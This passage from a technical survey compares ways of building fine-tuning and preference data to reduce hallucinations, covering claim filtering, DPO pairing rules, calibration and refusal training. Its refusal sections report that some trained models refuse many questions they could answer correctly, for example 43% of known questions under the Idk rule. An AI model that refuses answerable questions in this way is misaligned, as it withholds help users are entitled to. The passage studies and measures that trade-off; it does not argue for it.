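Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but its model refused to write about 252 of the 500 people and made half as many correct claims. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, it averaged 8.0 false claims per biography instead of 15.6, though it also made fewer true ones, 10.3 instead of 14.7. Its average on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9, close to the 69.8 of the model trained on reference text.

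UNIT-cut is arguably the better choice where coverage matters. It removed about a third of the wrong claims in biographies and almost none of the correct ones.

Part of Recall Rewrite's lead also comes from the 302 refusals in its training data. In a separate experiment with the same filter but only 100 refusals, the supported share was 43.9% on biographies, slightly below UNIT-cut, and 82.8% on WildHalu, still ahead. The evidence that testing recall works better than measuring uncertainty is therefore weaker than it looks in the main table.

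Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published the model after each stage of its training. They could therefore compare a small filtered dataset with the later stages of a full training process.

| OLMo 3 7B model | WildHalu, supported | Biographies, supported |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 30.7% |
| After preference optimisation | 76.6% | 45.7% |
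| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% |
| Open Assistant, reference text | 77.9% | 37.3% |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% |

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite beat every official version. On biographies, it ranked between the last two official versions, with fewer correct claims than either. This comparison is rough because the official models were trained on different and more extensive data. It also doesn't show whether later training would add to the gains from Recall Rewrite or replace them.

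Training on more data didn't solve the problem. Qwen 3 4B trained on Tülu 3, a much larger supervised dataset, reached 79.1% on WildHalu and 34.4% on biographies. The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct model scored higher than every Open Assistant version, at 85.9% and 60.5%, and also produced more correct claims. Its developers have not published the training data, so the reason is unclear.

### Why do the results for unfiltered text conflict?

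Training on unfiltered model text raised FActScore on biographies by almost 4 points in a 2024 experiment but lowered the share of supported claims by 2 points in a 2026 experiment, although both used Open Assistant. Results from 2025 were mixed. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* tested a related target, the best of five uncorrected model answers, in mathematics, medicine and coding. Training on this target did worse than training on the reference answer in 10 of 12 cases, usually by a few points. These tasks depend on skill as well as knowledge, but the results also provide no evidence that a model's own text is a better target simply because the model wrote it.

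Switching the fine-tuning target from reference text to the model's own unfiltered text removes true claims the model doesn't know but adds false claims it generates. Whether the switch improves factuality depends on how common each kind of claim is.

The model's size probably matters. Before fine-tuning, 53.1% of what Llama-2 70B wrote in biographies was true. Small models tend to know less about obscure people. Qwen 3 4B got only 36% of its claims right after standard fine-tuning, so its own answers to factual prompts probably contained many more errors than Llama's.

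The benefit of replacing reference text with the model's own answers also depends on how much of the reference text the model already knows. By the Recall Rewrite test, Qwen 3 4B already knew 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the Open Assistant answers, so replacing those answers could remove only a modest number of unknown claims. The reference biographies in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* were Wikipedia openings about thousands of people, many of them presumably unfamiliar to a 7-billion-parameter model, so the model's own answers could more easily outperform them as training targets.

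No experiment has varied these two factors separately, and the studies also differed in how they sampled answers and sorted prompts. But filtering removes false claims in either case, which would explain why filtered model text did well in both the 2025 and 2026 studies.

### What does filtering throw away?

Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims from the Open Assistant answers, and many of them were true. It is meant to remove true claims that the model doesn't know, but some removals were mistakes. One reference answer said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw passed because its questions were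 easier.

About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of the ten answers. Another 19% had no contradicting answers and were removed only because too few answers clearly supported them. Becker and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that allowed no contradictions, which reduced the share of knowledge-dependent claims kept from 79.4% to 62.3%. With the number of training refusals fixed, the supported share on WildHalu rose by only 1.5 points, while the number of correct claims fell from 6,006 to 5,312. Much of the additional material the stricter rule discarded was probably worth keeping.

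Using the model's own text as the target loses different facts. That text may omit a fact from the reference answer that the model could have stated correctly, so the fact never reaches the dataset. Sampling more answers or asking for a longer draft recovers some of these facts, but Recall Rewrite finds them more directly by questioning the model about each claim in the reference answer.

Rewriting can also damage an answer. When GPT-5-mini removed one claim about the programming language Rust from a coding answer, it also rewrote the code. In the 2025 study, when the researchers put test biographies through the external filter and merging steps, only 94.4% of Mistral's resulting claims had support. Of 20 faulty examples they examined, 5 contained falsehoods introduced by the merging step.

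### How much does claim-level filtering cost?

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5-mini fees for all 3,468 prompts, or about 1.3 cents each. Writing the questions accounted for almost two thirds of this. At the same rate, a million prompts would cost about $12,700. These fees don't include running the base model, which has to produce ten answers for each of the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims, or nearly 400,000 in total. Becker and colleagues see the method more as a precise diagnostic tool than as a complete way to build large datasets.

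UNIT-cut needs no sampled answers, because it works from the probabilities of the words in each claim. A trained probe also takes little compute to run. Both still require a language model to split texts into claims and put them back together.

Changing the training method, as self-distillation does, avoids work on individual claims. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers on Alpaca, the model kept slightly more existing knowledge than with self-distillation (86.0% accuracy on known facts, against 85.2%). But its answers received a lower preference score from a judge model (47.2%, against 52.3% for self-distillation and 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning). Becker and colleagues regard such methods as independent of the choice of target, so a developer could combine them with filtering, though neither team tested this.

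## How should sampled answers be paired for preference optimisation?

Six of the ten sampled answers to the Toledo District question named Punta Gorda, and supervised fine-tuning can use only those six. Preference optimisation can also use the four wrong ones, as rejected answers.

SFT and DPO correct the model differently. Suppose again that each town is a single token with its own score. A step of SFT on "Punta Gorda" raises that town's score and lowers every other town's score in proportion to that town's probability. A step of DPO on "Punta Gorda" against "Belmopan", a mistake that the model actually makes, raises Punta Gorda's score, lowers Belmopan's by the same amount and leaves Dangriga's unchanged.

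Pairing has another advantage for longer answers. Two biographies of the same person from the same model usually share a layout, a tone and many claims, and SFT on the better one reinforces all of these. When the two are paired, much of what they share cancels out, and the model learns from the differences between the chosen and rejected texts. Ideally, the only consistent difference is that the chosen text is more truthful.

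Both responses must answer the same question. The derivation of DPO gives every response an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to question $x$, which nobody can compute in practice. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to one question removes it, but with two different questions it would remain. A question therefore needs at least one right and one wrong answer to produce a right-against-wrong pair. If the success rate is 0.95, all ten samples will be right about 60% of the time, leaving nothing to pair.

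*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with DPO on short Chinese questions drawn from an online encyclopedia. The model, Baichuan1, answered 48.2% of the test questions correctly before training. SFT raised this to 51.3% when it used one of the model's own correct answers per question, and to 52.4% when it used all of them. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers reached 58.3%. It still reached 57.4% with about a seventh of the questions, so its advantage didn't depend on having more data. Adding an SFT stage before DPO lowered the result to 54.7%.

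### Four pairing rules

Suppose a model writes four biographies of one person, and the grader finds that 90%, 80%, 75% and 50% of their claims are true. The pairing rule determines which of these biographies are paired with each other.

| Rule | Pairs in this example | What the pairs emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair with unequal scores | 6 | The full ranking, including small differences |
| Best against worst | 1 | The largest difference |
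| Every pair at least 20 points apart | 3, all with the 50% biography rejected | Differences too large to be mostly grading noise |
| A random right answer against a random wrong one | None, because it needs right-or-wrong grades | The model's most common mistakes |

The first two rules have more in common than the pair counts suggest. If there are $n$ responses with different scores, the one ranked $k$ is chosen in $n-k$ pairs and rejected in $k-1$. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the net weight on that response is

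$$(n-k) - (k-1) = n + 1 - 2k$$

With ten responses, the weights run from +9 for the best to −9 for the worst, and the middle responses have weights close to zero. Using every pair is therefore a softer version of pairing only the best response with the worst.

It is also more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose each biography has 25 claims and the grader misjudges 10% of them at random. If two biographies truly differ by 5 percentage points, the grader will put them in the wrong order roughly a third of the time. For a true difference of 20 points, the chance is about 3%. Requiring a minimum gap removes many of the unreliable pairs, but also discards some pairs with real but small differences.

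Pairing only the best and worst responses usually gives a large gap too. But grading errors are more common at the extremes, since a response can rank first partly because the grader scored it too high. The worst response may also have an unrelated fault, such as ending mid-sentence, and the model then learns to avoid that fault instead of false claims.

Short answers are graded only as right or wrong, so each pair can match a right answer with a wrong one at random. This is useful because it rejects each mistake about as often as the model makes it. In the Toledo example, three of the four wrong answers are Belmopan, so a random pair rejects Belmopan 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and kept at most eight random pairs for each, which stops questions with an even mix of right and wrong answers from dominating the dataset. They counted "I don't know"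 as wrong, so some pairs may have taught the model not to refuse.

Lin and colleagues compared two of the rules in their main experiment with Llama-2 70B, where the model wrote four answers to each instruction. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced 3,315 pairs and a FActScore of 44.9% on biographies. Taking every pair with a gap of at least 0.2 produced 5,126 pairs and a FActScore of 45.0%, but a slightly lower win rate according to a judge model (50.7% instead of 51.7%). The choice of rule made little difference in this experiment, although the two sets of pairs must have overlapped heavily because there were only four answers per instruction.

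### FactTune: every unequal pair

Tian and colleagues used every pair with unequal scores in their 2023 method, FactTune.

1. Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke.
2. A grader scored every response, either by checking its claims against Wikipedia or by measuring the model's confidence in them.
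3. For each prompt, a program formed all possible pairs, dropped ties and marked the higher-scoring response as chosen.
4. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled responses, good and bad, and then applied DPO to the pairs.

Step 4 used the unfiltered responses to teach the format and left the selection of claims to the pairs. The tests covered 125 other people and 100 other conditions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, with the average number of correct and wrong claims per response:

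| Model | Biographies, correct / wrong | Biographies, share correct | Medical, correct / wrong | Medical, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2, pairs graded by confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-2, pairs graded against Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |

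The ICLR 2024 version of the paper reports error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. The first preprint gave 58% and 40%. The published counts match the medical figure, but for biographies the share of wrong claims fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, a 47% reduction.

The SFT-only model is a better baseline for judging the pairs, because it was trained on the same sampled responses. Compared with that model, training on Wikipedia-graded pairs cut the error rate on biographies by 62% and increased the number of correct claims. However, FActScore was used both to rank the training responses and to score the test answers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-graded model more fluent than the SFT-only model in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the confidence-graded model.

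When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, Wikipedia-graded pairs raised its share of correct claims by only about 5 points in both biographies and medicine, possibly because Llama-1 had written the pairs and its mistakes and phrasing may have differed from the chat model's. Training Llama-2-Chat on pairs from one subject raised its scores on the other by about 2 points, so a small part of the effect carried over.

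### Where should the chosen answers come from?

Making the chosen answers as truthful as possible seems a sensible way to teach truthfulness. A model writes more accurate biographies with documents in its prompt, so a dataset builder could use those biographies as the chosen answers and biographies the model wrote from memory as the rejected ones.

Lin and colleagues compared two ways of pairing answers in a pilot with Llama-2 7B. For one dataset, the model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and they used FActScore to pick the better one in each of the 45 possible pairs per person. For the other, the chosen biographies came from the model with retrieved passages and the rejected ones from the model without them. Training on the pairs written from memory reduced errors. Training on the pairs that used retrieved passages increased the number of wrong claims per biography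 from 23.7 to 34.9 and slightly reduced the number of correct ones.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mask-DPO*, and Zhang and colleagues found it with Baichuan1. The table compares the three studies. The percentages are FActScores for Lin, the share of sentences without hallucinations for Gu, and the share of questions answered correctly for Zhang, so they can be compared only within a study.

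| Study | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Model, from memory | Model, from memory | 37.9% | 41.6% |
| Lin | Model, with documents | Model, from memory | 35.7% | 23.5% |
| Gu | Model, from memory | Model, from memory | 49.2% | 77.5% |
| Gu | Another model | The same other model | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| Gu | Model, with documents | Model, from memory | 49.2% | 39.4% |
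| Zhang | Model, from memory | Model, from memory | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Zhang | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Zhang | Model, with documents | Model, from memory | 48.2% | 18.2% |
| Zhang | GPT-4 | Model, from memory | 48.2% | 5.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute their result to facts in the documents that the model hadn't stored, the same kind that do harm in SFT.

Chosen answers from another model can't be the whole explanation. In two of the datasets in Zhang's experiments, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers. Accuracy stayed about the same when GPT-4 also wrote the rejected answers, but collapsed when Baichuan1 wrote them, because the model could then tell chosen from rejected without considering whether either was true.

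DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and it can use any consistent difference between them to do so. If the chosen answers are all terse and the rejected ones are all in the model's usual style, the model can widen the gap by moving away from that style. This also lowers the probability of its own correct answers, which share that style.

Gu's results show some sign of such a shortcut. After training on document-assisted answers, the model wrote 2,224 sentences in reply to the test questions, up from 937. The number of correct sentences nearly doubled, but the number with errors almost tripled. The model had apparently learned to write in the detail that documents make possible, even when it had no documents.

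Pairs in which another model wrote both sides are safer, though the evidence on how well they work is mixed. In Gu's study, they produced about a third of the improvement that the model's own answers did. In Zhang's study, Qwen2-7B rose from 56.3% to 58.2% when trained on pairs from Baichuan1, and to 58.8% when trained on its own. But the Baichuan-trained version won only 39% of comparisons with the original Qwen2, as scored by a judge model, while the version trained on Qwen2's own answers won 58%. Short factual answers may transfer between models better than long ones, because they contain less style to imitate.

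Both answers in a pair should come from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. Documents can still help if the grader uses them to decide which answer is better, as in FactTune.

### What if both answers are partly right?

Long responses usually mix true and false statements. Suppose the chosen biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has five true and five false. Ordinary DPO promotes the two false sentences in the chosen biography and penalises the five true ones in the rejected biography, so it pushes seven of the twenty sentences in the wrong direction.

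Mask-DPO leaves those seven out of the loss. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence, and the response with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest share the rejected one. The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s \in C_w} \Delta(s) - \sum_{s \in F_l} \Delta(s)\Big]\Big)$$

$C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the chosen response, $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one, and $\Delta(s)$ is the change in the log-probability of sentence $s$ given the text before it. The masked sentences stay in that preceding text, so the model may still learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

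Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. Masking raised the share of sentences free of hallucinations from 68.4% to 77.5%, and the number of correct sentences from 447 to 548. One would expect this increase in correct sentences if ordinary DPO had been suppressing true statements in rejected responses.

ANAH-v2 had also selected the training pairs, which may exaggerate the benefit. On FActScore, the model scored 19.4% before training, 23.4% after training without masking, and only 25.6% with masking. On biographies, a task outside the training data, training with masking raised the score from 30.3% to 39.4%. The score rose because the model made about half as many wrong claims, but it also made fewer correct ones, 12.2 per biography instead of 16.8.

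Covering more topics also helped. Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. If the number of samples is fixed, it is probably better to add topics before adding more questions about each one.

Short questions avoid the problem of mixed answers, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues give for training on them. Training on their pairs also improved Qwen2-7B and Baichuan1 on tests of general skills, while their own versions of FactTune and FLAME had mixed effects on those tests.

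### Correcting pairs that favour the false answer

Many developers already have preference data that people or judge models labelled for general quality. These labellers sometimes chose a fluent false answer over a plain true one, such as a confident statement that Sydney is Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes F-DPO, a method for repairing such data.

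It gives every response a label $h$, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the chosen response has a hallucination and the rejected one does not, the method swaps them. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda(h_l - h_w)]\big)$$

After swapping, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 when only the rejected response is false and 0 otherwise, so the margin affects only right-against-wrong pairs. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100 in their main experiments. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's training weight in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time the gap between the two values of $\Delta$ reaches 20. With the margin, the weight starts near 1 and is still above 0.99 at that gap. The model therefore keeps learning from these pairs long after their weight would have become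 small in ordinary DPO, which also lets it move further from its starting point.

For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate (the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10) was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, which shows that general preference data can be badly suited to reducing hallucinations. F-DPO lowered the rate in six. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% after ordinary DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone and 0.8% with both.

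GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the models may have learned its particular standards. TruthfulQA provides some independent support, as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with a single correct choice rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

F-DPO's pairs came from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and from correct responses into which a language model had inserted plausible errors, rather than from the model's own answers. Inserted errors give a clean contrast because the two texts can be nearly identical apart from the false claim, but the model being trained might never have made those mistakes. The same swap and margin would work with sampled answers, though a swap is unnecessary if the truth grader orders the pairs from the start.

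In the experiments, removing pairs in which both responses are false lowered the hallucination rate in two of five models and raised it in three. Such pairs teach the model to prefer one false response to another, but they may also carry useful information about relevance or clarity.

### Length as a hidden difference

Chosen and rejected answers can differ systematically in length even when both come from the same model. Judges of general helpfulness tend to favour longer answers. Graders that measure the share of true claims can favour shorter ones, because a biography whose five claims are all true scores higher than one with eighteen true claims out of twenty.

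To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 70B on instruction-following pairs, factuality pairs or both. The win rate is against the model trained only on instruction-following pairs.

| Pairs used | Biography length | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | Baseline | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Instruction-following | 22% longer | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
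| Factuality | 5% shorter | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 14% longer | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

Training on pairs chosen for helpfulness made the model write more, and most of the additional claims were wrong. Training on factuality pairs reversed this on biographies, but the judge favoured the resulting answers less often. Combining both kinds of pair avoided that drop and removed over half of the additional errors. The researchers also discarded any factuality pair whose two responses differed by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale, so that the responses in the remaining pairs would differ mainly in factuality.

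*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese research group built preference data for its new open models while directly limiting the length difference within each pair. Each model wrote four answers per prompt at temperature 1, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. The group used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. It then removed any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

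The scores measured helpfulness, of which correctness was only one part, and also safety for some prompts. But the length limit would work equally well with a factual grader. It caps the length difference within each pair but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the chosen answer were always 40% longer, every pair would pass and the model would still learn to write more. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers would reveal such a bias, and dropping some pairs of the more common kind (chosen answer longer or chosen answer shorter) would correct it.

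### Why pairs go stale

A set of pairs contains the mistakes a model made when it was sampled, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. Suppose DPO raises the probability of "Punta Gorda" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of "Belmopan" from 0.3 to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair still has about 81% of its original weight, although the model now gives that wrong answer only once in a hundred samples. The remaining 9% of the probability is on other towns, and the dataset may contain few or no pairs that reject them.

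There are three ways to organise the sampling:

- **One dataset.** Sample and grade once, then train. This is the cheapest option and makes the data easy to inspect, but the pairs describe the starting model throughout.
- **Repeated rounds.** After each round of DPO, sample the updated model, grade the new answers and build new pairs.
- **Online reinforcement learning.** Sample and grade new answers throughout training, and update the model from each batch.

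The third option is closely related to the first. In the 24 right-against-wrong pairs from the Toledo example, each of the six right answers appears four times and each of the four wrong answers appears six times, so their weights at the start of training are +4 and −6. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of online reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers and weights each one by its grade minus the group's average. With grades of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.6 and the weights are +0.4 and −0.6, which is the same ratio. GRPO also needs both right and wrong answers to a question, because if all ten are right, every weight is zero.

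The methods differ after that first step. DPO keeps training on the same ten answers, while GRPO samples new answers and catches any mistakes that have replaced the original ones. GRPO therefore needs the grader to run throughout training, which takes a lot of compute if the grader checks long answers claim by claim. This also gives the model more chances to exploit the grader's flaws.

Repeated rounds, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments with adaptive sampling, are a compromise between fixed pairs and online training. Zhang and colleagues found that gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of fixed pairs, so each additional pair helped less. They suggest, but did not test, repeated rounds or online training as ways to get more from the same questions.

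Even a single dataset should be built from the answers of the model that will be trained on it. Liu and colleagues built separate pairs for their 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models from each model's own answers, although both had been trained on the same supervised data.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) directly compared DPO on fixed pairs with online training by GRPO and found little difference in accuracy. Qwen3-4B was trained on seven tasks for 1,600 steps with each method, and its average accuracy was 81.3% with DPO and 80.6% with GRPO. On TriviaQA without documents, the only task of the seven that directly tests recall of facts, accuracy was 54.2% before training, 53.3% after DPO and 54.4% after GRPO. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to gain.

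### Does DPO make confidence less reliable?

Xie and colleagues, who were mainly interested in calibration, argue that SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, so its probabilities remain meaningful, while DPO and reinforcement learning reward it for moving ever more probability to the preferred answer. If this makes the model overconfident, agreement among its sampled answers would be an even weaker sign that they are right.

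For open-ended questions, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For tasks with a fixed list of labels, they used the probability of the label. They then calculated AUROC, which is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

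| Qwen3-4B | AUROC, seven tasks | Calibration error, seven tasks | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| SFT | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.908 | 0.050 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.851 | 0.172 |

SFT was clearly the best of the three on both measures. But the claim that DPO degraded the model's confidence holds only for average AUROC, which fell by 0.021. Much of that decline came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Calibration error improved, which the researchers attributed to higher accuracy, and both measures improved on TriviaQA.

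The result also may not apply to pairs of sampled factual answers. Four of the seven tasks ask for a label from a fixed list, so a wrong answer can be taken from the list without sampling the model. The training data also included the questions about whether an answer was correct, so SFT trained the model on the same judgement that the test measured on open-ended tasks.

Xie and colleagues recommend a short final stage of SFT on the model's own correct answers for models that have already been through reinforcement learning. This stage could also follow DPO, but they did not test that order. Anyone who uses a model's confidence after preference training, whether to grade new samples or to decide when it should refuse, should first measure its calibration again.

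## When should the training target be a refusal?

The model never answers the Benedict question correctly, so there is no correct sample to train on, and training on the reference answer risks making its other answers worse. A dataset builder can leave the question out or use it to teach the model to say it doesn't know.

Questions that the model sometimes gets right are harder to decide. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. Answering is better than refusing when

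$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the cut-off is a success rate of 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, the cut-off is 0.75. The Toledo question has a success rate of 0.6, so its training target should be an answer in the first case and a refusal in the second.

### The Idk dataset

Cheng and colleagues called their dataset of answers and refusals Idk, for "I don't know". They built it for Llama-2-7b-chat as follows.

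1. Take the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA and set aside a tenth for validation.
2. Sample ten answers to each question at temperature 1.0.
3. Check whether each answer contains the reference answer.
4. If all ten are correct, use one of them as the target. Otherwise, use a fixed refusal that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".
5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

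This rule is very cautious. Its effective cut-off is a success rate of about 0.93, which would suit someone who considers a wrong answer roughly 14 times as bad as a right one is good. Lower cut-offs produced more correct answers and fewer refusals.

The test set was 11,313 other TriviaQA questions. The same rule labelled 45.1% of them known. After SFT, the model refused 84% of the unknown questions, but also 43% of the known ones. It answered only about a third of all questions and got 83% of those right.

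### Refusals in preference pairs

SFT on this dataset never teaches the model that a refusal can be a mistake, but training on preference pairs can. Cheng and colleagues built these pairs in four steps.

1. Fine-tune the model on half of the Idk dataset, so that it learns to refuse.
2. Sample fresh answers from this model to the questions in the other half.
3. For known questions, mark a correct answer chosen and the refusal rejected.
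4. For unknown questions, mark the refusal chosen and a wrong answer rejected.

The same refusal text is therefore chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. Making it more likely on every question would lower the loss on unknown questions but raise it on known ones, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. This removes the kind of shortcut that ruined pairs whose chosen and rejected answers came from different models.

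The table shows the results as percentages of all test questions. The "truthful" rate adds correct answers to refusals of unknown questions.

| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, unknown refused | TriviaQA, truthful | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for refusals | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 69.9 |
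| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 65.2 |
| SFT with a caution instruction | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 15.4 | 72.3 |

The best-of-ten method trains a reward model on the preference pairs and uses it to pick one of ten responses from the SFT model. The method had the highest truthful rate on TriviaQA, but it was only 1.1 points ahead of DPO and has to generate ten responses to every user question.

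Compared with SFT, DPO raised correct answers on TriviaQA by 10.7 points and lowered justified refusals by 7.6. On Natural Questions it raised correct answers by 5.0 points and lowered justified refusals by 8.4, so its truthful rate was lower than SFT's. The model had trained only on TriviaQA, and 75% of the Natural Questions test was unknown to it, compared with 55% of TriviaQA. Greater willingness to answer does more harm when more of the questions are unknown, so the better method depends partly on what users will ask.

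The truthful rate also favours caution, because a question that a model gets right nine times out of ten will usually count as unknown, and refusing it then scores as well as answering it correctly.

DPO needed one adjustment. The trained model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal text, so the researchers added a small SFT term for the chosen responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

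DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the SFT term counteracts this by rewarding a high probability for the chosen one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the truthful rate rose from 66.1% to 77.9%, and larger values gave smaller gains. When the known threshold was 0.5, the model trained with DPO alone already reproduced the refusal text, and adding the SFT term lowered the truthful rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

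Some of the improvement at the stricter threshold may come from how the researchers detected refusals. They searched for the fixed text, so a reply that admitted ignorance in other words could count as a wrong answer.

### Can an instruction set the level of caution?

Training with a fixed threshold gives the model one level of caution. To make the level adjustable, Cheng and colleagues combined ten Idk datasets, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and an eleventh in which every target was a refusal. They added an instruction to each question that gave a "knowledge expression confidence level" equal to 1.1 minus the threshold. At level 0.1, the model should answer only if all ten of its samples were correct, and at level 0 it should refuse every question.

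With six correct answers out of ten, the target for the Toledo question would be "Punta Gorda" at levels 0.5 and above, and a refusal at levels 0.4 and below. The user could then choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. At every threshold tested, this version had a higher truthful rate than a model trained with SFT for that threshold alone.

These tests used levels that had appeared in training. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on targets that depended on a threshold in the prompt and found that the model's decisions did not consistently follow thresholds absent from training. Adding one line to the prompt also made the model stop refusing. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but failed a test of whether it followed its training rule.

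Without such training, a model's refusals may depend more on whether it is offered the option to refuse than on the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points. Developers who offer an adjustable caution setting should therefore check that changing it changes the model's behaviour, including at levels between those used in training.

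### R-Tuning: keep the answer and add a doubt

A dataset can mark a question as unknown to the model and still include its answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. Each training target consisted of the reference answer, a question asking whether the model was sure, and either "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

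After training, the model answers the question, then labels its answer sure or unsure. The user gets an answer even when the label is "unsure", and a program can use the probability of "sure" to rank answers by confidence. But the dataset also teaches the model facts that are new to it, which Gekhman and colleagues later found harmful in long training. R-Tuning trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the damage.

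Zhang and colleagues used a score called average precision to measure how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than without it (78.1%) on subject areas left out of training.

A variant labeled questions without checking whether the model's answers were right. The model answered each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers got the label "I am unsure". This variant did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. A single answer is a very noisy measure of what the model knows, so sampling ten may have helped more than skipping the correctness check hurt. But the variant would label the Volvo B58 question "sure", because the model almost always gives the same wrong answer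 to it.

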